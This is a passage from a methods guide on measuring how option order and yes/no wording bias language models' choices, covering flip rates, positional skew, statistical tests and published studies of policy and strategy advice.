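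Officials also ask about one policy at a time, for example "Should the government adopt licensing?" A "yes" can reflect the model's judgment of the policy, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward the first option, since "yes" usually comes first in the instruction "answer yes or no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

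Huang asked whether a model approved of an action and, in a separate call, whether it opposed it. Half the prompts offered "yes or no" and the other half "no or yes". For licensing, the four combinations might give these invented shares of answers in favour of the policy:

| Question | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of licensing? | 40% | 50% |
| Do you oppose licensing? | 70% | 60% |

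If the model treated the two questions as opposites and had no bias, all four figures would be the same. The difference between the rows is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 with "yes" first and 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 with "no" first. Huang splits these differences as follows:

effect of the word = ½ × (−0.30 + −0.10) = −0.20

effect of the place = ½ × (−0.30 − −0.10) = −0.10

This imaginary model leans towards the word "no" and, less strongly, towards whichever word comes second. The average of the four cells, 55%, estimates its support for licensing with both effects balanced out.

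The word "yes" still carries a positive verdict, so Huang added prompts in which the model answered with a letter. In half of them A meant yes and B meant no, and in the other half the meanings were swapped. The two questions, two letter meanings and two printed orders make eight prompts. They can reveal whether a model favors positive verdicts, which would make it approve when asked if it approves and oppose when asked if it opposes.

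Bias differed greatly between models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no version, at −0.08, but the lettered prompts showed a pull of 0.42 towards the positive verdict. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", this pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, so it may depend on those two verbs. A model with no view could also reasonably answer "no" to both questions, so a tester should try more than one pair of wordings.

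The choice between letters and words as option labels also matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when yes/no replaced neutral A/B labels in English questions, models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent B, depending on the model.

### Sending the prompts

Each prompt needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its answer to the first ordering may simply repeat it for the second. The official should also send requests directly to the provider's programming interface where she can, because other software may add its own text. When Huang reached Gemini 3 Flash through a separate client program, its ratings correlated at only 0.70 with those from direct requests. Huang attributes the difference to context that the client added.

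Even at temperature 0, the tester also has to resend some prompts unchanged to measure repeat disagreement. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different replies. The repeats are needed even when a model's total score is stable. Lelièvre and colleagues ran 899 questions 20 times on eight models, and the standard deviation of a model's accuracy never exceeded 0.43 percentage points, but changes in individual answers could still have cancelled out. The simplest plan is to send every ordering the same number of times, because a model's answers may vary more under some orderings than others.

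The tester should keep the model version, temperature and reasoning setting the same throughout, and record them with the dates. Providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two of Huang's dilemmas between rounds of data collection. For the same reason, the tester should mix the orderings together and send them over the same period. If one ordering goes out on Monday and another on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday will look like an order effect.

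### Recording the answers

The tester should save the full lettered list with each reply to compare answers by policy rather than by letter. In the grid above, D means licensing in the second prompt and strict liability in the third.

Jeong and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly with an ordinary option list, 67.1% without option letters, 64.6% with shuffled options, and only 23.8% with both changes, which is close to chance. They conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts. But a scoring script that mismatched the shuffled options and the answer key once the letters were removed would produce a similar score, so a tester who sees such a drop in a permutation test should check the script first.

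Refusals and unclear replies need their own category. If a model declines to answer mainly when voluntary commitments are listed first, dropping those replies would hide an order effect. Free-text memos need a separate scoring method.

### What the test costs

The number of calls is the product of the number of scenarios, the number of orderings, and the number of times each prompt is sent. The last column of the table assumes 40 scenarios, with each prompt sent three times.

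| Design for five options | Calls for one scenario, sent once | Calls for 40 scenarios, sent three times |
|---|---|---|
| All orderings | 120 | 14,400 |
| Rotations | 5 | 600 |
| Rotations and their reversals | 10 | 1,200 |

The neighbour-balanced set for five options also has ten orderings, so it costs the same as rotations with their reversals and gives better coverage.

When money is short, extra orderings are usually more useful than extra repeats, as long as some repeats remain. In Huang's rating questions, random variation between repeats accounted for a median of only 9.8% of the variation between different forms of the same question. Didenko and colleagues cite an older fixed-budget comparison in which GPT-4's verdicts matched people's 62.5% of the time when part of the budget went on swapped positions, and 60.9% when all of it went on repeats. That difference is small, but it is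 in the same direction.

### Designs that hide the bias

A common shortcut is to shuffle the options once for each question. Over hundreds of questions, this keeps a preference for the first option listed from consistently helping the same kind of option, which is useful for measuring average accuracy. But the tester gets only one answer per question, so they can't see whether a different order would change it. For an official with one question, a single shuffle only replaces one arbitrary order with another.

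Reversing the list fully tests two options, because only two orders exist. With three options, reversal leaves the middle one in place, so a model that always picks the middle position, as GPT-4o-mini did with some of Yin and colleagues' paint colours, would look consistent. With four options, reversal tests licensing only in the first and last positions. Ok and colleagues point out that the answer to a question can stay the same under every rotation and still change under reversal, so testers should run both when they can.

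The source of the scenarios can also bias the test. Suppose a tester collects past government decisions and always lists the adopted policy before the rejected ones. If she keeps that order in the test, a model that always picks the first option will seem to agree with every government in the collection.

Didenko and colleagues had a similar problem with their scenarios. They scored each model by how often it chose one side of a value scale, such as secular over sacred. That side was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, so a model that favours the second option would get a higher score whatever its values. They kept the order fixed in the main experiment because a pilot had found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have the pilot's sample size or results. They plan to rerun some models with both orders.

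A balanced set of orderings would also remove this problem for the government decisions. When rewriting the options, the tester would still have to cut any extra detail that the records give about the adopted policy.

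## Measuring the order effect and separating it from random variation

After collecting the replies, the tester needs to know how often the recommendation changes when the order changes, and which list positions the model favors. She also needs to know how often the recommendation would change even if the order stayed the same, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Flip rate, skew and the pooled figure

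Suppose the official asks about her four policies for ten countries, using all four rotations for each, which gives 40 answers. The *flip rate* is the share of scenarios (here, countries) in which the chosen option changes across the orderings. The model's recommendation changes in four of the ten scenarios, so the flip rate is 0.40. The table shows those four. All the figures are invented, and L, R, S and V again stand for licensing, incident reporting, strict liability and voluntary commitments.

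| Scenario | Choice under LRSV | Under VLRS | Under SVLR | Under RSVL | Lines chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | V | S | S | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | L | V | L | R | 1, 1, 3, 1 |
| 3 | L | V | V | L | 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | L | V | L | S | 1, 1, 3, 2 |

Of these 16 answers, 10 fall on the first line, 3 on the second, 2 on the third and 1 on the fourth. As shares, that is 0.625, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.0625, where an even spread would put 0.25 on each line. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of these shares:

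skew = √{[(0.375)² + (−0.0625)² + (−0.125)² + (−0.1875)²] / 4} = 0.221

It is 0 when the flipping answers are spread evenly and 0.433 when all of them fall on one of four lines.

Many studies report only the pooled standard deviation of selection rates (the *pooled figure* from here on), calculated from all the answers together, which here number 40. Under rotations, each stable scenario puts one answer in each list position, so the six stable scenarios add 6 to each position's total. The totals are 16, 9, 8 and 7, and their shares have a standard deviation of 0.088. This equals the other scenarios' share of the answers (0.40) multiplied by the standard deviation for those scenarios alone (0.221).

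Ok and colleagues prove that this always holds for a balanced set of orderings. Let F be the flip rate and K the number of places. Let g(r) be the share of the flipping scenarios' answers that fall on place r, and f(r) the share of all answers that fall there. Stable scenarios make up 1 − F of the total and put 1/K of their answers on each place, so

f(r) = (1 − F)/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

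f(r) − 1/K = F × [g(r) − 1/K]

Every deviation from an even spread among all the answers is thus F times the deviation among the flipping ones, and the same is true of the standard deviations:

pooled figure = flip rate × positional skew

These measurements don't require an answer key, so they work for policy questions, but each option must appear equally often in each position. If licensing were listed first in two of four randomly chosen orderings, a model that always recommended licensing would seem to favour the first position. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orderings, the product differed from the pooled figure by about a sixth in the median case. Subtracting the unevenness from the stable questions removes this error.

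If a model refuses to answer under one ordering, the orderings are also no longer balanced. Ok and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered under every ordering. A tester can do the same for this calculation, as long as she reports the refusals separately.

### Models with the same pooled figure

The identity matters because a pooled figure can hide very different behaviour. Here are two more invented models, each tested on ten scenarios under four rotations.

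| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that flip | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Flipping answers on lines 1 to 4 | 9, 2, 1, 0 | 14, 7, 6, 5 |
| All answers on lines 1 to 4 | 16, 9, 8, 7 | 16, 9, 8, 7 |
| Flip rate | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Positional skew | 0.295 | 0.110 |
| Pooled figure | 0.088 | 0.088 |

The official could use most of Model X's recommendations without worrying about the order of the options, but hardly any of Model Y's. The two models may also need different corrections, since some methods mainly reduce the skew and others mainly reduce the flips.

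Ok and colleagues found this in real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same pooled figure, but from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. They also compared base models with their further-trained versions. When the flip rate and the pooled figure both clearly changed, they moved in opposite directions in about one comparison in six. In those cases, a tester who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that the order effect had grown when the model was changing its answers less often, or the reverse.

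With two options, the pooled figure is how far the first place's share of the choices is from one half. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this for 21 models that judged pairs of chatbot replies. Skew cannot exceed 0.5 with two places, so if there are no ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the pooled figure. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which implies a flip rate of at least 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, but that alone doesn't show that it is reliable, because a model could flip on half the pairs and still score close to zero if its flips favoured each place equally often.

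Skew can also miss a preference when opposite leanings cancel out. Pooling Brocai and Becker's school texts and essays, on which GPT-5.4-mini leaned in opposite directions, would show much less skew than either set has alone. Calculating skew separately for each kind of question is therefore safer.

Small samples can show a skew by chance. Sixteen answers scattered at random over four lines would typically give a skew of about 0.11, so some of the official's 0.221 could be due to chance.

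### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Identical prompts can receive different answers even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to batching. A server processes several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences affect only the last digits of the probabilities, but they can change the answer when the top two candidates are almost equally likely.

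Nearly tied options are the most likely to switch places, both when the same prompt is repeated and when the options are reordered. One reply per ordering is therefore not enough to separate the order effect from random variation.

Random variation alone can produce a high flip rate. Suppose a model recommends licensing 80% of the time and incident reporting 20% of the time, whatever the order. Two identical calls will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Four calls under four rotations will all agree with a probability of 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41, so the scenario will count as a flip 59% of the time. A tester might mistake the difference between 32% and 59% for an order effect, but it arises only because four calls have more chances to disagree than two.

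### Reordered calls against repeated calls

A fair comparison between repeating a question and reordering its options uses the same number of calls for each. Ok and colleagues did this for three closed models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects, including anatomy and abstract algebra. They measured repeat disagreement by sending the first ordering twice. They measured reorder disagreement by comparing the answers from the first ordering with those from each of the other three rotations and averaging the results.

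| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Repeat disagreement | Reorder disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.210 |

For Sol and Terra, changing the order altered the answer about as often as repeating the same prompt did. The researchers could distinguish the difference from zero only for Luna, where it was 4 percentage points. Luna's flip rate of 34% overstates the effect of order, because Luna also gave a different answer to the identical prompt 17% of the time.

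These numbers don't transfer easily to policy advice because they come from exam questions and one-letter replies, which can't vary in the ways a long argument can. Ok and colleagues also say that the measurements can't identify how much of each flip rate is due to the order. The rate of repeat disagreement can also vary between studies of the same model. Huang, Teng and colleagues found that Luna repeated its answers to identical requests, so a tester should measure repeat disagreement on her own prompts and settings.

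Ok and colleagues repeated only one ordering, which is another reason for caution. In an invented example, a model recommends licensing 60% of the time under one ordering and 90% under another, and otherwise recommends incident reporting. Two calls with the first ordering would disagree 48% of the time, but two calls with different orderings would disagree only 42% of the time. Reordering would appear to make the model more consistent, even though it moved support for licensing by 30 percentage points.

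Repeating both orderings solves this. Two calls with the second ordering disagree 18% of the time, so the average repeat disagreement is 33%, and the reorder disagreement is 9 points higher. In general, if pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of choosing option i under the two orderings, then

reorder disagreement − average repeat disagreement = ½ × Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the order changes none of the probabilities. In a sample, the measured difference can still be slightly above or below its true value.

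### When the order matters more than chance

Other systems also change their answers clearly more often when the options are reordered than when the same request is repeated. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Their tasks came from political science, such as deciding which of two European parties is further to the right. When they repeated 493 requests unchanged, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order produced flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%, and the favoured position differed between studies. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) compared repeats with reordering on classification questions. Variation between repeats was about a quarter of the variation between orders in each of three comparisons.

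Norman and colleagues found models that were both highly repeatable and strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet the share of their choices that went to the first-listed option was more than 10 percentage points above or below half. A model can be both because always picking the first option is perfectly repeatable. So the official can't rule out an order effect by asking her question five times with the options in the same order and getting licensing every time.

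A more thorough design collects many replies in each order. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), each model answered each question 21 times in one order and 12 times in the other. In 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, all 33 answers were the same, so neither chance nor order made a difference. Across the whole set, models chose an answer only 2.1 percentage points more often when it came first.

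Some published figures mix order effects with random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of replies 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it may include order effects as well as chance because the order of the two replies varied randomly between trials. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

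Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that this kind of measure combines position bias with randomness. In their main test, they ran two Qwen3 models ten times each and found that the overall inconsistency score barely changed. That doesn't show that the individual verdicts were stable, because a judge that tossed a coin for all 9,750 pairs in that test would also get nearly the same score every time, around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

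### A sign test for pairs

With only two options, a simple test can show whether flips favour one position more than chance would explain. Suppose a tester shows a model 100 pairs of policies in both orders (the figures are invented). The model picks the same policy both times in 70 pairs, whichever policy is listed first in 22, and whichever is listed second in 8.

If the order had no effect, the model would be just as likely to choose the option listed first both times as the option listed second both times, however random its choices were. Suppose the model picks licensing over its rival with probability p in either order. It chooses the first option both times when it picks licensing in one order and the rival in the other, which has probability p × (1 − p). Choosing the second option both times has probability (1 − p) × p, which is the same. The 30 flips should therefore behave like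 30 tosses of a fair coin, where a split of 22 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.016. That is reasonable evidence of a preference for the option listed first, and getting it required no repeated calls.

This test applies directly to the counts that Zhang and colleagues collected from pairs of summaries. GPT-4o-mini chose the summary in first place both times in 27 cases and the one in second place both times in 273, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 38 and 68, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Zhang and colleagues estimated this model's bias as negligible, but even a weak preference becomes statistically significant with enough flips.

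The sign test assumes that the comparisons are independent. The six pairs from the official's four policies are not, because each policy appears in three of them. If she has many scenarios, she can record which position won more of the flips in each scenario and run the sign test on those results.

A 15 to 15 split in the flips would not show that the order has no effect. The flips might be random, or the model might favour the first place for some pairs and the second for others. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by comparing how often the model's choice changes when the options are reordered with how often it changes when the same prompt is repeated.

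### Shuffling the tags for longer lists

Longer lists need a different test. Each saved reply is tagged with the ordering that produced it. If order makes no difference, any other arrangement of the tags within a scenario would have been equally likely. The tester therefore shuffles the tags at random among the four replies in each scenario, works out which line each chosen policy would then have been on, and recalculates her measure. She repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the measure is at least as large as its value with the original tags.

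In the official's first flipping scenario, the model chose L, V, S and S, and three of them were on the top line. There are 12 distinct ways to arrange these choices among the tags, and only the actual one puts three answers on the top line. Over the four flipping scenarios, the top line received 10 answers, compared with an average of 4 when the tags are shuffled. Only about 1 shuffle in 650 puts 10 or more answers there, so p is about 0.0015. The stable scenarios don't affect p, because they put one answer on each line however she shuffles the tags.

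That p-value is valid only if she chose to test the top line before she saw the answers. Otherwise she should use the pooled figure, because it rises when answers cluster on any line. Its p-value will usually be larger.

Statisticians call this a permutation test, which is easy to confuse with the option permutation test. The statistical test reorders only the tags on replies the tester already has, so it requires no new calls to the model.

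With one reply per ordering, the flip rate can't serve as the measure, because shuffling the tags doesn't change how many different policies the model chose in a scenario. To detect any order effect, including preferences that cancel out across scenarios, the tester needs at least two replies per ordering. She can then shuffle the tags as before, using the gap between reorder disagreement and repeat disagreement as her measure. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to free text, comparing the change that an altered prompt causes with the model's own variation between samples.

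An ordinary chi-square test, which compares the number of answers on each line with an even spread, is a poor substitute when the orderings are rotations. For the official's totals of 16, 9, 8 and 7, it gives a p-value of about 0.17. It treats the 24 stable answers as independent draws, although the rotations guaranteed that they would be spread evenly. Ok and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating all the answers to one question as a group. Even with this deliberately cautious test, they found an uneven spread in nearly two fifths of their pairings of open models with benchmarks, but none in the three closed models.

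The chi-square test is appropriate when the tester shuffles the options independently for every call, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). A Claude model gave 29,580 answers to scenarios about nuclear escalation, each with five options. It chose the first-listed option 22.1% of the time, compared with 20% for an even spread. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁷ after adjustment for 32 such tests, so the bias almost certainly exists. But the p-value does not show whether the bias is large enough to matter, and the pooled figure is only about 0.011.

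### When a test finds nothing

A small sample can easily miss an order effect. If only five pairs flip, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, even when all five favour the same place. If none of ten scenarios flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With no flips in 100 scenarios, that limit falls to 3%. These limits assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the questions the official cares about.

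*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shows how an equivalence test can make a null result more informative. Shuffling the answer choices on 77 questions from the American law school admission test produced no significant change in accuracy for any model, but 77 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. A larger experiment used 1,037 questions and an equivalence test, in which the researcher first chooses a difference too small to matter, here 2 percentage points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data ruled out a larger difference on all three sections of the exam.

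The smaller models in that study changed 25% to 30% of their answers after the shuffle, with about as many gains as losses in accuracy. The paper attributes these changes to randomness. That may be right, but the new order could also have moved many answers, some onto the correct option and others off it, without changing overall accuracy. Sending the original order again would show how many answers change without shuffling.

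Very easy questions can also hide an order effect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba on four models in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models answered nearly every question correctly, so few answers could change with the order of the options. GPT-6.1 Sol's low flip rate on MMLU may partly reflect how easy the questions were for it, so it is weak evidence about how the model would choose between licensing and incident reporting.

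An official with one important question doesn't have to generalise to other scenarios. If she runs all 24 orderings and gets licensing every time, she has tested every order, but the model might still answer differently if asked again. If she sends each ordering three times and all 72 replies recommend licensing, the average chance of a different recommendation on any one call is probably below about 4%, at least for that wording and that version of the model.

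## How far order moves choices between policies and strategies

Most tests of option order use exam questions or pairs of texts, so their results may not apply to choices between policies. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* provides more direct evidence. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia asked models to make policy choices that people had already made, then reversed the order of the two options in every choice.

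### Replaying people's policy choices

The choices came from three public websites. The Chilean site showed visitors pairs of policy proposals from the 2019 political agenda and asked which one they would prioritise. Similar sites ran in France and Brazil around the 2022 presidential elections. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, 65,360 in all.

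For each choice, the model received the person's age and sex, usually a political self-placement such as 4 out of 10, and the two proposals, labeled A and B. The researchers prompted it to simulate this person's decision and reply with one letter and no explanation. They used temperature 0 and switched off the models' reasoning. They then swapped the proposals between the two letters and compared which proposal the model chose. Because A still came first, the swap can't separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position.

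The models were Gemma 4-12B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3-14B, all open models of moderate size. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia chose them from nine after seeing some results, but for reasons unrelated to order, such as how often a model's answers matched those of the people it was simulating.

The table gives the share of choices that flipped. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts that included the person's political self-placement, and the second is for prompts that omitted it.

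| Model | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-12B | 22.1% / 16.6% | 21.2% / 12.3% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 31.2% | 24.1% / 18.7% | 26.3% / 23.4% |
| Ministral 3-14B | 21.4% / 22.0% | 22.1% / 25.9% | 23.9% / 30.2% |

The rates range from about one choice in eight to nearly one in three. The many choices involve only 90 proposals in Chile, 120 in France and 67 in Brazil, and other proposals might give different rates. When the researchers accounted for this, they estimated a range of about 25% to 37% around the 31.2% for Qwen in Chile.

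Leaving out the line about the person's self-placement made Gemma less sensitive to option order in all three countries and Ministral more sensitive in all three, even though that line has nothing to do with the order of the options.

Gemma and Qwen leaned towards answering A, and Ministral towards B. For France and Brazil, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia report the share of A answers, counting both orders equally, so a model without a lean would score 50%. On the Brazilian choices, Gemma reached 63.6% with the self-placement included, and Ministral fell to 36.3% without it.

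These shares also reveal which way the flips went. A model whose choice flips has given the same letter twice, while a model that sticks to one proposal gives one A and one B. It follows that

share of pairs answered A twice = share of A answers − ½ × (1 − flip rate)

For Gemma in Brazil, that is 0.636 − ½ × (1 − 0.284) = 0.278, so Gemma answered A both times in about 98% of its flips. By the same calculation, Ministral answered B both times in about 95% of its flips on the Brazilian choices without self-placement.

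The researchers don't report how often these three models changed their answers when a request was repeated, but the direction of the flips helps show whether chance caused them. By the logic of the sign test, random variation can't explain such lopsided results. It could explain more of Ministral's flips in France with self-placement included, which split 42% to A and 58% to B, although Ministral may also have favoured A for some pairs and B for others. In a side experiment with a smaller Qwen model, also at temperature 0, only 11 of 1,991 identical requests got a different answer, so chance probably played a small part in the main experiment too.

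### A gain that depended on the order

The original prompt gave a Chilean's self-placement as a number out of 10, with no indication of which end of the scale was left. In a follow-up with Qwen3-32B, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia specified that 1 meant the extreme left and 10 the extreme right, and used equivalent wording for the five-point scales in France and Brazil. They were testing whether the model's choices would then be closer to those of the people it was simulating.

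| Country | Change in agreement with people, original order | Change, reversed order | Average | Flip rate before and after clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | +5.0 points | +3.4 points | +4.2 points | 31.1%, then 25.5% |
| France | +12.1 points | −6.0 points | +3.1 points | 24.1%, then 37.5% |
| Brazil | +13.2 points | −5.8 points | +3.7 points | 26.3%, then 43.1% |

In France and Brazil, the clearer prompt seemed to make the model much more human-like in one order and less human-like in the other. This happened because the data files always list the proposal that the person chose before the one they rejected, so a model that always answered A would agree with everyone in the original order and with no one in the reversed order.

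Half the difference between the two orders therefore measures how much the model's bias towards A increased, about 9 points in France and 9.5 in Brazil. The average of the two orders measures the improvement with that increase cancelled out. Testing only the original order would have given a gain between three and four times too large.

The clearer prompt also made the model more sensitive to order in these two countries. The share of pairs that Qwen answered with A twice rose from about 19% to 34% in France and from about 22% to 39% in Brazil, while the share answered with B twice fell slightly. The pull towards A seems to have grown stronger, since one would expect both shares to rise if the new wording had only made the proposals seem closer in merit. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia don't identify the reason, and they tried the change on only one model. Still, the official should repeat her order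 test after improving a prompt, even if the change is unrelated to the options.

### When flips cancel out

The Chilean files don't have this problem, because people's preferred proposal came first about as often as second. Always predicting the letter people chose more often would have been right only 50.9% of the time. Reversing the order changed 31.1% of Qwen's choices, but its agreement with people was similar in both orders (52.3% and 53.6%) because about as many choices moved towards the person's real answer as away from it.

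Reversing the order also had little effect on how well Qwen reproduced Chile's political divide with the bare scale. For each proposal, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia estimated how much more the right favoured it than the left did, first among people and then among the simulated people. They measured how well the two sets of estimates matched on a scale from −1 to 1. Qwen scored −0.44 in the original order and −0.47 in the reversed order, so it had the divide roughly backwards in both.

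In Brazil, the corresponding scores were 0.41 and 0.04, so the model appears to capture some of what divides Brazilian voters in one order and almost none of it in the other. The file order probably explains much of this difference, because a model that leans towards A tends to reproduce people's real choices in one order and the options they rejected in the other.

This partly supports Brocai and Becker's argument that flips on individual pairs can average out over many comparisons. The flips averaged out in Chile, where the order was unrelated to the answers, but not in Brazil, where the order was related to them.

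### Proposals on the same topic

People on these sites often had to compare proposals on different topics, such as health and pensions. The official is comparing several ways to deal with one problem, which is closer to a choice between two proposals on the same topic. Only 3,367 of the 39,820 Chilean choices were of this kind.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia examined choices within the five topics that had enough of them: the economy, education, health, housing and transport, and modernising the state. Across the combinations of topic, model and prompt, reversing the order of the proposals changed between 14% and about 70% of choices, with most rates between 20% and 35%. The highest and lowest rates call for caution because some topics are small. Housing and transport, for example, had 261 choices among only eight proposals, which can form 28 pairs. If a model barely favours one proposal over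 the other in one of those pairs, and the pair comes up for many simulated people, that pair alone can move the topic's rate by several percentage points. The results give no reason to think that choices within a topic are less prone to order effects than choices across topics.

A larger limitation is that the models were asked to choose as a particular citizen would, whereas the official asks which policy would work best for a country. A model's answer to the official's question may be firmer than its guess about a citizen's preference, particularly when the prompt describes that citizen only by an age, a sex and a number. The experiment also used moderate-sized models and barred them from reasoning, which differs from how an official would use a leading commercial system. The rates show that order can change many policy choices, but they don't estimate how often it would change the advice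 the official receives.

### Seven business strategies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) did ask models for advice, in this case about company strategy. For their Harvard Business Review article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, they made models choose between two opposing strategies in each of seven areas. The choices included making a distinctive product or competing on price, using AI to assist workers or to replace them, and investing for the long term or pursuing short-term profit.

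The researchers first tested seven models and services, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, running each question 50 times. On most questions, the answers clustered on the fashionable side, such as distinctive products, assisting workers and the long term. The researchers then ran over 15,000 trials on GPT-5 with altered prompts that reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, required a list of pros and cons, or promised a reward. Only some of these trials tested the effect of order.

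In five of the seven areas, changing the prompt moved the answers by 22% on average, and the researchers attribute most of that to option order. Reversing the order alone made the favoured answer 19% less likely. In the other two areas, distinctiveness versus price and assistance versus replacement, no prompt change lowered the likelihood of the favoured answer by 2% or more.

The article does not state whether the 19% fall is in percentage points or is a proportion of the original share. The difference would be small if GPT-5 had chosen the favoured strategy 90% of the time, because a fall of 19 points would leave 71% and a proportional fall would leave 73%. From a starting share of 60%, the results would be 41% and 49%. The favoured strategy would remain the more common answer if it started above 69% on the percentage-point reading, or above 62% on the proportional reading.

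Romasanta and colleagues take the order effect to mean that the direction of the model's bias "may itself be random". That claim is stronger than their average supports, because a strategy that falls from 90% to 71% when the order is reversed is still the usual answer, although a manager who asks only once becomes more likely to get the alternative. The effect does imply that the original order inflated the model's preference for the fashionable strategies. In this example, the average of the two orders, 80.5%, is a fairer estimate of how strongly the model favours the strategy. If the comparison of the seven models also used a single order, some of the preferences it found may be overstated in the same way.

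The researchers also varied the company, from a technology start-up to a bank or a non-profit, and the amount of detail about it, which moved the share of favoured answers by 11% on average. The order of the options apparently affected GPT-5's advice at least as much as facts about the company did, whereas a good adviser would ignore the order and pay close attention to the company. The comparison is rough because the two averages don't cover the same questions.

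### A foreign-policy benchmark that leaves order open

The best-known test of models on foreign policy, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), does not settle how much option order affects the models' choices. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Their experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then substituted different countries to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three lettered options, and put them to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

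Jensen and colleagues knew that small changes to a prompt can alter the answers, so they had at least two people who had not written a scenario check it for wording that might favour one response. They also ran the commercial models five times and reported the variation. These steps can catch loaded phrasing and random variation, but they cannot detect a preference for the letter A. Jensen and colleagues do not report shuffling or reversing the options.

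Position bias weakens comparisons between models. According to CSIS's public dashboard, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the use of force in about 17% of two-option escalation scenarios, against about 45% for the smallest Llama model. Option order could produce part of such a gap. In the replayed Brazilian policy choices without self-placement, Gemma answered A 56.9% of the time and Ministral 36.3%. Two models with those leans and identical views on foreign policy would appear to differ by about 21 percentage points if the forceful option always came first.

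That is close to a worst case. In the examples Jensen and colleagues print, the forceful option does not always have the same letter, so some of the position bias would cancel out. Their models may also be less biased. The 28-point gap is probably mostly real, but finding out how much of it is would require running the scenarios in the other order.

The comparisons between countries are more reliable. Models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more often than to China and Russia. Each model answered similar questions with different country names, so any bias towards a particular letter affects all the countries. That bias could widen or narrow the gap between them, but it is unlikely to have created it. Jensen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only scenarios common to all five of their main countries and got largely the same results.

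Another finding is more vulnerable to position bias. Models chose the strongest form of intervention less often when the list included a middle course, and the researchers conclude that models tend to avoid extremes when they can. In the three-option examples they print, the middle course is always B, so a model that favors the second option would look moderate. Adding a third option also takes some answers from the other two regardless of order, so the researchers' explanation may well be right. Putting the middle course at A and C in some of the prompts would test that explanation.

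### Five options and ten

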